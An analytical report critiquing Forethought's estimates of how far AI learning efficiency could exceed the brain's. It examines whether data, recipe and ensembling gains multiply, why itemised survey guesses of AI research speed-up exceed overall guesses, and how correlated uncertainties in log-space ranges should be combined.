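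Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have increasingly chosen data that teaches the skills they care about. Millidge suspects that an older model such as Llama 2 still beats the newer Qwen3 at predicting obscure forum posts, a skill nobody considers important. If so, the measured progress from better data will be larger on a test of useful skills than on a test of loss on general web text.

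Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0X gain and better recipes gave 3.7X. Data therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains in log space (own calculation: 1.08 of 1.65 OOMs).

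Patel and Han's own figures suggest that the two gains are not mostly independent, although the paper describes them that way. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57X a year, or about 15X over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44X (own calculation: 1.57⁶ and 12.0 × 3.7). The shortfall is 0.47 OOMs, slightly more than in the transformer experiment. The error bars don't explain it, because the low ends of the separate yearly gains still multiply to 26X over six years, while the high end of the combined gain is only 20X (own calculation).

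They argue that the data and recipe effects are independent because a model that adds the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But an additive model can fit well even when the gains overlap heavily. Suppose better data alone raises a score by 10 points, a better recipe alone raises it by 6, and both together raise it by 12 instead of 16. The combined gain is a quarter smaller than expected, yet an additive model still explains 95% of the variation (own calculation from the four scores 0, 10, 6 and 12).

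The shares also depend on which improvement comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 system, data adds 12X when it comes first, and the newer recipe then adds only about 1.25X. If the recipe comes first and adds 3.7X, data then adds about 4X (own calculation from the combined 15X). Data contributes more in either order, but "12X from data and 3.7X from models" can't be a breakdown of a 15X total.

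Patel and Han also caution that data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text. And many model improvements made it possible to train large models, for example by keeping training stable. An experiment with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of these improvements.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600X less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting this into 6X from cheaper hardware, 5X from learning algorithms, 2.5X from making better use of the hardware and 8X from data. On that split, data would account for 0.9 of the 2 OOMs from software (own calculation). The four factors are guesses chosen to multiply to the known total, so they can't be used to test whether gains multiply.

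The same essay describes a way to count hardware progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5X software gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same 1.5X twice.

### Applying the shortfall to gains over the brain

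The shortfall in the transformer experiment can't simply be subtracted from Forethought's list, because the experiment doesn't show how to scale it up from four small gains to seven potentially huge ones. The table shows how several simple scaling rules would change the high end of 14 OOMs (own calculation from the measured and predicted gains).

| Rule | New high end |
|---|---|
| Subtract the same 0.43 OOMs | 13.6 OOMs |
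| Subtract 0.14 OOMs for each gain after the first | 13.1 OOMs |
| Keep the same share as in the Retro comparison, using training curves (78%) | 11.0 OOMs |
| Keep the same share as in the LSTM comparison (67%) | 9.4 OOMs |
| Keep the same share as in the Retro comparison, using fitted lines (23%) | 3.2 OOMs |

The experiment gives no reason to prefer any one of these rules. The last rule would put the high end below Forethought's low end of 4 OOMs.

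The correction could even have the wrong sign. As the toy table in the first section showed, when improvements strengthen each other, the product of their individual gains is too high if each is measured last, as in an ablation, but too low if each is measured first. Forethought's interviewees probably imagined measuring each one first.

The four transformer components are also unusually similar. All are small changes to how signals and updates move through the same network, and none was worth much more than 2X. Forethought's list includes changes to both the data and the learner. The gains from some of these may multiply exactly, as the gains from better data and from a better balance between model size and amount of data do under the 2022 scaling law.

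The shortfall Patel and Han found when combining data and model recipes is a closer comparison, particularly if they measured both gains from the 2019 system. But the separate gains total only 1.65 OOMs and come from small language models. The high end of Forethought's list covers more than eight times as many OOMs, for learners that nobody has built.

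## Training with fixed data and unlimited compute

The undertrained-brain calculation gets its 4.7 OOMs by replacing most of the brain's synapses with more data than an animal lives long enough to collect. AI developers are running into a milder data limit, since spending on training compute grows about 4X a year and the supply of web text grows about 3%. Several groups have therefore run experiments that hold data fixed while increasing compute. The results show what very large learners are useful for and which data-saving methods work only in combination.

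### Four ways to reuse 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. By the Chinchilla rule, that much text suits a model with 10 million parameters. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, up to 140 times that size.

The baseline repeats the data and makes the model bigger. According to an earlier result cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. After more passes the model overfits, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Bigger models overfit too, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The baseline's best loss was 3.75, and spending more compute in the same way would have raised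 it.

The next method is stronger regularisation, which makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay tuned for each model size, loss kept falling as size increased, and the fitted curve approaches 3.43 as model size goes to infinity.

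An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the members separately on the same text, each with a different random start and data order. As the number of 300-million-parameter members grows, the loss approaches 3.34, or 3.27 with training settings tuned for the ensemble. Making the members larger as well lowers the limit to 3.17.

| Method | Best or limiting loss | Data saved against the baseline |
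|---|---|---|
| Repeated data, larger models | 3.75 | 1X |
| Plus stronger regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29X |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | about 3X |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 | about 3.7X |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17X |

The last column shows how many times as much data the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The two approximate figures are this report's own calculations from the midpoints of the published ranges for the data-scaling fits. The 5.17X is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and reached 3.75X, while the best single model reached 2.09X.

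### Gains that need other gains

Dividing 5.17 by 2.29 gives a 2.26X gain for ensembling, but gains measured in sequence always multiply to the total. Other results from the same experiments are more informative.

The benefit of a larger model depends on regularisation. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 with the usual weight decay, but by about 0.3 with tuned weight decay (own calculation from the fitted curve). When every model used the weight decay that suited the smallest one, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. A researcher who had tried larger models without changing the weight decay would have seen little benefit. In this case, multiplying the gains from each change, measured separately on the old system, would underestimate their combined gain.

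Ensembles do best when each member makes twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay. Those settings raise the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71, but they lower the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues think members that overfit slightly may each pick up different features of the text. The multiplier for training longer therefore depends on whether the models are ensembled.

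Ensembling also requires members that are large enough and trained for long enough. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large regularised model. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for enough training, using a budget of only four passes over 100 million tokens. One model trained for all four passes reached a loss of 3.365. When the passes were split equally between two models, the ensemble's loss was 3.501, and with four models it was 3.687.

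A gain can also vanish when the starting point changes. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished language model, on mathematical text. Repeating the data and ensembling still helped, but extra weight decay didn't. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained on the full 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5X saving in data. That figure overstates the benefit of ensembling because the comparison model kept its original settings. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller training batches alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

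### An open competition on 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition in which everyone gets the same 100 million tokens and the lowest loss wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, and its list of records gives the loss after each change. Mandal and colleagues ran ordinary training on 100 million to 2 billion tokens and published a reference curve that shows how much data such training needs to reach a given loss. The table gives our own interpolations from that curve for the main records.

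| Change | Loss | Cumulative data gain | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large, heavily regularised model | 3.402 | 3.9X | 3.9X |
| Average eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2X | 1.35X |
| Four changes to the model's design | 3.185 | 6.4X | 1.22X |
| Train each model 1.5X as long | 3.166 | 6.9X | 1.08X |
| Train each model partly to imitate the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0X | 1.16X |
| Later changes, up to April 2026 | 3.001 | 12.1X | 1.51X |

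Contestants also added the four design changes to a single model in a track limited to one hour, which lets us test whether the gains multiply. The changes lowered that model's loss from 3.376 to 3.295, a data gain of 1.23X. In the ensemble, they gave a gain of 1.22X (own calculations). These changes and ensembling therefore multiplied almost exactly, unlike the components in the transformer ablations. However, this result comes from a few competition runs, and small tuning changes could have affected either figure.

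The gains from other changes depended more on the budget. A new schedule for weight decay and the learning rate gave a data gain of 1.03X in the one-hour track and 1.16X in the two-hour track (own calculation). Model size had a similar effect to the one Kim and colleagues found. A model with 1.4 billion parameters beat one with 2.7 billion until Q Labs added heavy regularisation, but by April 2026 the one-hour record had gone back to a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

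Mandal and colleagues later raised the cumulative gain to 12.9X with a method called q0, using 960 passes over the data. q0 saves many copies of a model during one long training run instead of training each ensemble member from scratch. It also trains each copy partly to imitate the previous one and learns how much weight to give each copy's predictions. With 256 passes, q0 gave a gain of 12.0X, compared with 10.0X for an ensemble of eight separately trained models. Without the imitation step, it gave 10.8X (own calculation from the published loss).

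These multiples can't be compared directly with the 5.17X, because the competition's reference runs are much weaker at 100 million tokens than a model that repeats its data with good settings. As a result, the first entry in the table already scores 3.9X. The best q0 result improves on that entry by a further 3.3X (own calculation), which is closer to the 2.26X that Kim and colleagues gained beyond regularisation.

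The imitation step shows how much the measured gain from a single technique can vary between experiments. The gain was 1.16X when a contestant added the step to the ensemble, and 1.11X when Mandal and colleagues removed it from q0 (own calculation). *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful benefit from it in early experiments with a similar set-up.

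Baron and colleagues tested ensembling and adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to the model's size and the number of passes, separately and together, on 100 million tokens. Each improvement helped alone, and the combination helped most. An earlier recipe with neither reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more compute. The combined recipe got below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. On the competition's reference curve, that raises the data gain from 4.2X to at least 6X (own calculation). With only the weight decay and learning rate adjustments, the loss still eventually rose with more compute, so extra compute stayed useful because of ensembling.

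### Is the brain's size waste?

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists people's ability to learn from little data among the puzzles that scaling laws don't explain. The fixed-data experiments suggest a partial explanation, since a model far larger than the compute-optimal size can learn more from each example when no more data is available. The brain evolved under a similar limit on data. On this view, the brain's size is one source of its data efficiency, and a smaller brain with the same childhood would learn less.

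This weakens the case for a large gain from rebalancing but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the brain's size makes each of its data points worth 13 ordinary ones, which is about the best result in the competition. Under the 2022 scaling law, the gain from rebalancing would then fall from 4.7 to 2.7 OOMs (own calculation, keeping the brain's compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP).

The experiments also give little reason for the brain to be so large. The largest model Kim and colleagues trained had 7 parameters per token, and its loss was within 0.04 of the limit for infinite size. If the brain takes in one data point a second, it has 100,000 synapses per data point. If the same curve applied, a brain with a thousandth of the synapses would be within about 0.002 of the limit (own calculations). The mismatch is smaller if the brain takes in 1,000 data points a second, because it then has only 100 synapses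 for each.

Extra synapses might still be useful if they work more like an ensemble than like one network. Baron and colleagues give a rule for how many models to average, given the amount of data and compute. For 10⁹ data points and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule gives about 100 models (own calculation). This extrapolates to 6,000 times the largest budget they tested. These experiments also don't show that a brain is organised this way.

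Distillation can also get more out of scarce data without a larger model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model. Its loss of 3.36 was below the 3.43 limit for an infinitely large regularised model.

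They then replaced the ensemble with one 300-million-parameter teacher and trained a student of the same size. The student reached 3.43, so they matched the infinite-size limit without training a larger model. The student needed the original data mixed in, because one trained only on the teacher's text ended up worse than the teacher. So a learner may need a lot of computation per example without needing a lot of parameters. An AI developer can also train a large learner once and then run a small one, which a brain can't do.

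### The price in compute

The obvious objection to the large-brain argument is that these methods use more compute to gain data efficiency, while Forethought states its headroom in compute. The baseline would need 750 million tokens to match the five-member ensemble, but a 600-million-parameter model making four passes over them would use about a twelfth of the ensemble's compute. q0 processes 25.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, to match an ordinary run on 1.2 billion, so it uses about 21X the compute of an ordinary run with a model of the same size (own calculations from model sizes and passes). Including the ensemble's training, distilling the eight-member ensemble into one small model took about 27X the compute of training the best single model of that size (own calculation).

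These methods have compute multipliers below 1 if fresh data is freely available. If data is fixed, the multiplier has no upper limit, because no amount of compute can get the baseline's loss below 3.75. The same method can therefore have very different multipliers in a list of compute gains, depending on an assumption about data that the list may not state.

Even with data fixed, the size of a gain depends on the unit used to measure it. At 256 passes, q0 is worth 1.2X as much data as the ensemble of eight. It can also match that ensemble with 56 passes instead of 256, a 4.6X reduction. Both figures describe the same improvement, so a forecaster who put 1.2X under "data" and 4.6X under "algorithms" would be double-counting in the strict sense.

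The brain's size can't explain its supposed compute advantage over ASARA, because every extra synapse increases the compute the brain uses. Its size could explain some of its data advantage, but a learner that shrinks to the compute-optimal size would lose that part. Forethought's "more data" gain may therefore weaken one of the brain's strengths that AI is supposed to copy. This is an example of the interaction that would make the sum of the two gaps too large.

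Data efficiency does save compute when good data takes a lot of compute to make. In the earlier example of AI-generated training data, producing one new token takes as much compute as 33 more passes over an old one (own calculation: 200N / 6N). Heavy regularisation and repeated passes could then take less compute than generating more data, and the best model would be larger for its amount of data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

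## A survey in which itemised guesses exceeded overall guesses

The people interviewed for Forethought's list guessed each learning gain separately. Even if the gains multiply perfectly, these separate guesses may imply a different total from the one people would guess directly. A small set of interviews about the speed of AI research gives some evidence on this, because the interviewers asked the same people for both kinds of guess.

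Forethought cites these interviews in its August 2025 paper estimating how much ASARA would initially speed up software progress. Five AI researchers gave speed-ups with a geometric mean of 5X when asked directly about AI progress as a whole. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 14X.

The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their OOMs. The geometric mean of 2X and 50X is 10X, while the ordinary average is 26X. The gap between 5X and 14X is a factor of 2.8, or 0.45 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden doubled both figures, to 10X and 28X, because they assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress. Doubling both leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Their simulation uses a median of 8X, which is lower than either doubled figure.

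### What the five researchers said

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the questions and individual answers. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that AI had fully automated their company, with 30 fast copies of each person, as in Forethought's definition of ASARA, and that compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

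The interviewers asked first about a past project, then about how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. They listed possible ways around the shortage of compute for experiments only after those questions. The table converts the answers into multipliers (own calculation).

| Researcher | Overall speed-up | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments | Better use of staff and chips | Product of the four |
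|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3X | 1.3X | 1.15X | 1.05X | 1.2X | 1.9X |
| 2 | 3.3X | 1.5–2X | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | About the same as no bugs | Unclear |
| 3 | 20X | 2–5X | 2–4X | 10X | 10–100X | 400–20,000X |
| 4 | 2.5–10X | 2–5X | 2–5X | "Massively speeds things up" | Little effect | Unclear |
| 5 | 3–10X | 1.05X | 1.1–1.15X | 1.15–1.2X | 1.05X | 1.4–1.5X |

Only Researcher 3's itemised guesses clearly multiply to far more than the overall guess. Researcher 1's product is within the overall range, and Researcher 5's is well below it.

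The 5X is easy to reproduce using the midpoint of each range. The ten-year answers give 4.9X and the three-year answers give 5.0X (own calculation; Researchers 2 and 3 each gave only one answer, for other periods). The 14X is harder to reproduce because Forethought doesn't show its working and two researchers answered partly in words. The numbers in the table alone give 11X. Treating Researcher 2's three verbal answers as equal to the gain from having no bugs raises this to 15X. If Researcher 4's "massively" also means 10X, the result is 23X, and adding four further 2X gains that Researcher 2 mentioned makes it 41X (own calculations).

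The gap also depends heavily on Researcher 3's answers. In the version that gives 15X, leaving them out lowers the itemised figure to 4.0X and the overall figure to about 3.5X, so the gap almost disappears. The gap returns if "massively" means 10X, because the itemised figure is then 7X (own calculations).

### Why the parts might exceed the whole

Most of the itemised figures refer to how quickly the experimental part of a project would finish, while the overall question is about capabilities over many years. The list of items also leaves out faster coding and faster analysis of results, so the itemised guesses should multiply to less than the overall guess. This omission may explain why Researcher 5's itemised guesses multiply to less than their overall guess.

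One explanation for the excess is that the items overlap, so some gains were counted more than once. Forethought reports that "bugs" could include running an experiment and then realising that its question was misguided. Avoiding that mistake also counts as better experiment design, as does choosing the smallest scale that will answer the question. Some gains also reduce each other. Bugs waste little time in large experiments because developers often run them at a smaller scale first, so a lab that already does this has less to gain from perfect code.

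A shared bottleneck would have a similar effect. Suppose 14% of the time a project takes can't be shortened, perhaps because a long training run has to finish or a robot has to collect data in the real world. A 14X speed-up of everything else would then make the project only 5X faster (own calculation: 1 / (0.14 + 0.86/14)). Considering the items one at a time would not reveal this limit, because a 2X speed-up of everything else would still make the project 1.75X faster. The limit dominates only after several gains have accumulated. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, so they may have had it in mind when giving an overall figure and forgotten it when discussing the items.

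The overall guess may instead be too low because the researchers forgot some sources of speed-up. The interviewers suggested only items that a researcher hadn't already raised, so the researcher may not have had them in mind when making the overall guess. 14X is the better estimate if forgetting explains the gap, while 5X is better if the cause is overlap or a bottleneck. The script didn't repeat the overall question after going through the items, so we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

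### Unpacking a judgement

Psychologists have found a similar gap in judgements of probability. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people about the causes of death in the United States. One group on average put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58%. Other people judged heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) separately, for a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category like this "unpacking". They argue that people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, and that a more detailed description can remind them of cases they had overlooked or make those cases more prominent.

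People might instead take the mention of an item as a hint that it matters. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of married couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. The digit was arbitrary, so it gave no hint, but the average estimates for the ten digits still added up to far more than 100%.

Unpacking can also lower a judgement. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students short descriptions, such as one of a cheerful eight-year-old girl who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely the girl was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or the same phrase with horses instead of tarantulas.

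Across the descriptions, the average was 56% for the plain category, 57% when the question named a typical example like tarantulas, and 45% when it named an untypical one like horses. Merely having students memorise the untypical examples beforehand made no difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had earlier found that people thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from a natural cause. This contradicts support theory, in which an extra example should add evidence or leave it unchanged. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the evidence for the examples instead of adding it.

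The 1994 result on causes of death is closer to the AI survey than the 2001 result is, because people judged the parts separately and the researchers combined them, whereas the students in 2001 made one judgement about a longer description. When researchers multiply separate guesses, an item lowers the total only if a respondent rates it below 1X, and hardly anyone would say that eliminating bugs slows research. Ten unimportant items at 1.2X each would still multiply to about 6X (own calculation). Forethought's seven learning gains are more vulnerable to this problem, since each has a low end of at least 3X.

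These experiments don't show how large the effect would be for multipliers. The 73% is only 1.26 times the 58% (own calculation), but probabilities can't go above 100%, a limit that speed-ups don't have.

### When estimating by parts helps

Overall guesses can be badly wrong too. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median guess was 2,250, or 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People can guess a product far too low even when they see every factor, although the AI researchers had more than five seconds to answer.

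Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found that breaking a quantity into parts usually made estimates more accurate. They randomly split 151 students into two groups. One group guessed quantities outright, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in a year. The other estimated components, such as the population and the share of people who smoked, and the researchers did the arithmetic. Estimating by parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and helped most with the quantities students knew least about. On the tobacco question, 64% of the outright guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts.

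The benefit looked less general when MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested 280 people on ten problems. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and multiplying estimates of the parts was more accurate on five of those. The median error fell from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8 (own calculation from the average errors on the six problems). MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement because they subtracted the error factors when they should have divided them.

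The other four problems had answers of about 4,000 or less, and multiplying did worse on three of them. For the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, the typical error rose from 5X to 47X. This conflicts with the 1975 conclusion that the method carries little risk.

The direction of the errors is more useful here than their size. At least three-quarters of the outright guesses were too low on four of the ten problems, and at least three-quarters of the multiplied estimates were too high on three. On no problem were three-quarters of the outright guesses too high, or three-quarters of the multiplied estimates too low. In log space, the middle of the multiplied estimates was above the middle of the outright guesses on nine of the ten problems, and by more than an OOM on six (own calculations from the published quartiles). An itemised figure 0.45 OOMs above an overall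 one is therefore fairly ordinary, and doesn't by itself show that either is right.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend estimating by parts when the answer is both very large (seven digits or more) and very uncertain, and only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The errors in the parts also shouldn't lean strongly in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

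By this rule, the AI researchers should have guessed the overall speed-up directly, since 5X and 14X are not extreme numbers. Forethought's learning gains are better suited to itemised guesses, because the total is up to 14 orders of magnitude and few people have any intuition for numbers that large. But the students in these experiments multiplied quantities like the US population, which most people roughly know. It isn't obvious that the gain from "a better learning algorithm" is easier to estimate than the total gain over the brain.

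### Using both questions as a check

The interviews show that a researcher's separate guesses can multiply to far more than the same researcher's overall guess. They don't establish how often this happens, because Forethought found the five researchers through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also don't provide a correction for the learning gains. Subtracting 0.45 OOMs from Forethought's 14 would be arbitrary, because research speed depends on waiting for experiments and coordinating people, while learning efficiency is about how much one system learns from its training compute.

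Forethought reports no direct guess of the total learning gain to compare with its list. The closest is Davidson and Houlden's reaction that 14 OOMs seemed extremely high, but they had already seen the product of the listed gains. An estimator could measure the effect of order by asking some people for the total first and others for the parts first.

The itemised and overall questions need the same unit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, advises anyone surveying AI speed-ups to define the quantity carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual contributors. For learning gains, the unit could be the compute-equivalent gain. Estimators would then ask what each improvement contributes once the earlier ones are in place. Gains estimated in sequence are sure to multiply, though the estimates themselves may still be poor.

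When the two totals disagree, it would help to ask each person why before asking for a revised number. Someone who had forgotten a source should raise the overall guess, and someone who notices an overlap should lower the itemised total. Without the reasons, people may split the difference. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity in two ways tended to settle on a number in between.

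The estimator could also include a few questions whose answers have already been measured. For instance, people could guess the separate and combined gains from the four transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, before seeing the results. Someone who puts the combined gain at 10X, when the measurements gave 1.33X or 2.7X, probably shouldn't have much influence on an estimate of 14 OOMs.

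## Adding up uncertain ranges in log space

Forethought gives each of its seven gains over the brain as a range, so even if the gains multiply perfectly, the total depends on how the ranges are combined. Forethought gets 4–14 OOMs by adding the low ends together and the high ends together, but the total reaches 4 or 14 only if all seven gains fall at the same end of their ranges.

Oil geologists have the same problem when they estimate a reservoir by multiplying its area, the thickness of its oil-bearing rock and the amount they expect to recover. For each factor, they often state a figure that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding. The AAPG Wiki, from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, warns that multiplying three such figures gives a product with a 98.7% chance of being exceeded. If each figure instead has a 10% chance of being exceeded, the product has only a 1.3%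 chance. These percentages fit three independent factors with equal, bell-shaped uncertainty in log space (own calculation: 1.28 × √3 = 2.22 standard deviations). With seven factors, the product of the end points can be even more extreme.

### Independent errors and matching errors

Forethought doesn't state what probability its seven ranges cover. The simplest reading is that each gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and can't fall outside it. Each range then has its mean at the midpoint and a variance of w²/12, where w is its width. The seven means add up to 9 OOMs. If the errors are independent, the variances also add. The squared widths sum to 24, so the total has a variance of 24/12 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs. The middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 6.7 to 11.3 OOMs (own calculation).

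If the errors always match, so that every gain falls equally far up its range, the widths add instead. The total is then uniform from 4 to 14, and the middle 90% runs from 4.5 to 13.5. The mean is still 9. The two cases differ most in the tails. The chance of a total above 13 OOMs is 1 in 10 if the errors match, but about 1 in 7,700 if they are independent (own calculation).

"More data" accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the independent case, because its range is twice as wide as any other. Narrowing that range would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the total more than resolving all six of the others.

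The result also depends on treating the ranges as hard limits. The table shows the middle 90% of the total under other readings, with each gain following a bell curve in log space (own calculation).

| What each listed range covers | Independent errors (OOMs) | Matching errors (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possibility, uniformly | 6.7 to 11.3 | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| 90% of the probability | 6.6 to 11.4 | 4.0 to 14.0 |
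| 80% of the probability | 5.9 to 12.1 | 2.6 to 15.4 |
| 50% of the probability | 3.0 to 15.0 | −3.2 to 21.2 |

A bell curve is clearly the wrong shape for the last row, because a negative total would put the best possible learner below the brain. But the row is still worth taking seriously, because Davidson doubts his own ranges. If each range has only an even chance of containing the truth, the range for the total is wider than 4–14 even with independent errors. Adding end points exaggerates the spread that the listed ranges imply, but those ranges may be too narrow, and nobody knows how much of the first mistake the second cancels.

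### How strongly the errors go together

The errors are probably correlated, but not perfectly. Several things could push them in the same direction. An optimistic interviewee would tend to guess high on every item. Many of the items also depend on how close evolution came to the best possible design. If it came close, dropping constraints, combining good mutations and finding a better algorithm would all add little. Upward gains also have to be converted from better performance into compute, so a mistake in the conversion rule would affect several items at once.

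Other errors go in opposite directions. If the boundary between "biological constraints" and "a better learning algorithm" is uncertain, moving it shifts OOMs from one heading to the other, so the total is more certain than either part.

When the US Geological Survey (USGS) adds up estimates of undiscovered oil and gas, it uses a simple method to choose correlations between the extremes of independence and total dependence. USGS's *Aggregation and Dependency* describes how geologists compare each pair of deposit types on three attributes: the supply of oil or gas, the rock that holds it, and the trap that keeps it there. They rate the correlation for each attribute as high (0.9), moderate (0.5) or low (0.1), then average the three. A pair rated high, low and moderate gets a correlation of 0.5. For mineral deposits, USGS (2011) published a script that lets an analyst choose independence, total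 dependence or any set of correlations.

A forecaster could rate the seven learning gains in the same way, by asking which assumptions each pair shares. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would give a middle 90% of about 5.3–12.7 OOMs, and a correlation of 0.9 would give about 4.6–13.4 (own calculation, with uniform ranges). A moderate correlation therefore restores more than half of the width lost by assuming independence.

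Choosing the correlation is a judgement too. In *Uncertainty in sea level rise projections due to the dependence between contributors*, Le Bars points out that the uncertainty of total sea-level rise depends on how the uncertainties of its contributors are correlated. Grandey (2024) found that the assumed correlation between ice sheets can change the 95th percentile of their total contribution by about 50%. Estimates that linked the ice sheets only through global temperature showed little dependence, while collections of ice-sheet models suggested that East and West Antarctica might be strongly linked. A correlation between guesses about ideal learners is bound to be rough, since even physical models of ice leave this much room for disagreement.

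### Lowering only the top

Forethought lowered the top of its range from 14 to 10 OOMs and left the bottom at 4. Independent errors wouldn't justify this, because they make both extremes unlikely. They would raise the bottom as well as lower the top, keeping the middle at 9 instead of moving it to 7, as Forethought's change does. Sampling uniformly from Forethought's range gives a 45% chance of a total below 6.7 OOMs, compared with 5% for independent errors. The range also excludes totals above 10 OOMs, which have a 26% chance with independent errors and a 40% chance with matching ones (own calculations).

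Overlap alone wouldn't justify it either. If we accept every overlap among the four algorithm gains, which is the harshest case considered earlier, both ends of the range fall, to 2.5 and 10.5.

Together, the two corrections give a range close to Forethought's. In that harshest case, only four gains remain: the three data gains and one combined algorithm gain. If their errors are independent, the middle 90% is 4.3–8.7 OOMs, compared with 4.3–9.7 for a uniform range from 4 to 10 (own calculations). Accounting for overlap lowers both ends, and assuming independence then raises the bottom to about where it started. So someone could defend leaving the bottom at 4, but only by accepting all of the overlaps and almost no correlation. Forethought doesn't make this argument.

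### Adding the gap from ASARA to the brain

The last step adds end points again, combining 2–6 and 4–10 OOMs into the 6–16 OOMs that the simulation samples uniformly. Two uniform ranges produce a uniform total when their errors are perfectly correlated. This gives a 10% chance of a total above 15 OOMs. If the simulation drew the two gaps independently, that chance would be about 2%, and the middle 90% would shrink from 6.5–15.5 to 7.5–14.5 OOMs (own calculation). The median is 11 either way.

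These two errors may go in opposite directions, because the brain is the end of the first gap and the start of the second. If the brain learns more efficiently than Forethought assumes, the gap between ASARA and the brain is larger, but the gap between the brain and the limit is smaller. AI's existing advantages cancel for the same reason in the formula for combining the two gaps. If the errors were perfectly opposed, a first gap of 2 OOMs would go with a second gap of 10, and a first gap of 6 with a second of 4. The total would then range only from 10 to 12 OOMs (own calculation).

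That is far too narrow to believe, since much of the uncertainty has nothing to do with the brain. For example, nobody knows how much compute ASARA will take to train, and the guesses about ideal learners would be uncertain even if neuroscientists had measured the brain perfectly. But sampling uniformly from 6–16 implies that the errors are perfectly positively correlated, and it is hard to see why they would be.

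### The mean and the median of a product

The totals so far are in OOMs. Converting them back into factors can also mislead, because the average factor can be far larger than a typical one.

*Random multiplicative processes*, a physics teaching page from Clark University, gives an example in which a number starts at 1 and is repeatedly doubled or halved with equal probability. The most likely product is 1, from equal numbers of doublings and halvings. But each step multiplies the mean by 1.25, so after 20 steps the mean is about 87 (own calculation: 1.25²⁰). The rare sequences of mostly doublings produce very large products, and sequences of mostly halvings can't offset them because their products can't fall below zero. According to the same page, the average in a simulation will fluctuate until there have been enough trials to sample the rare large products properly.

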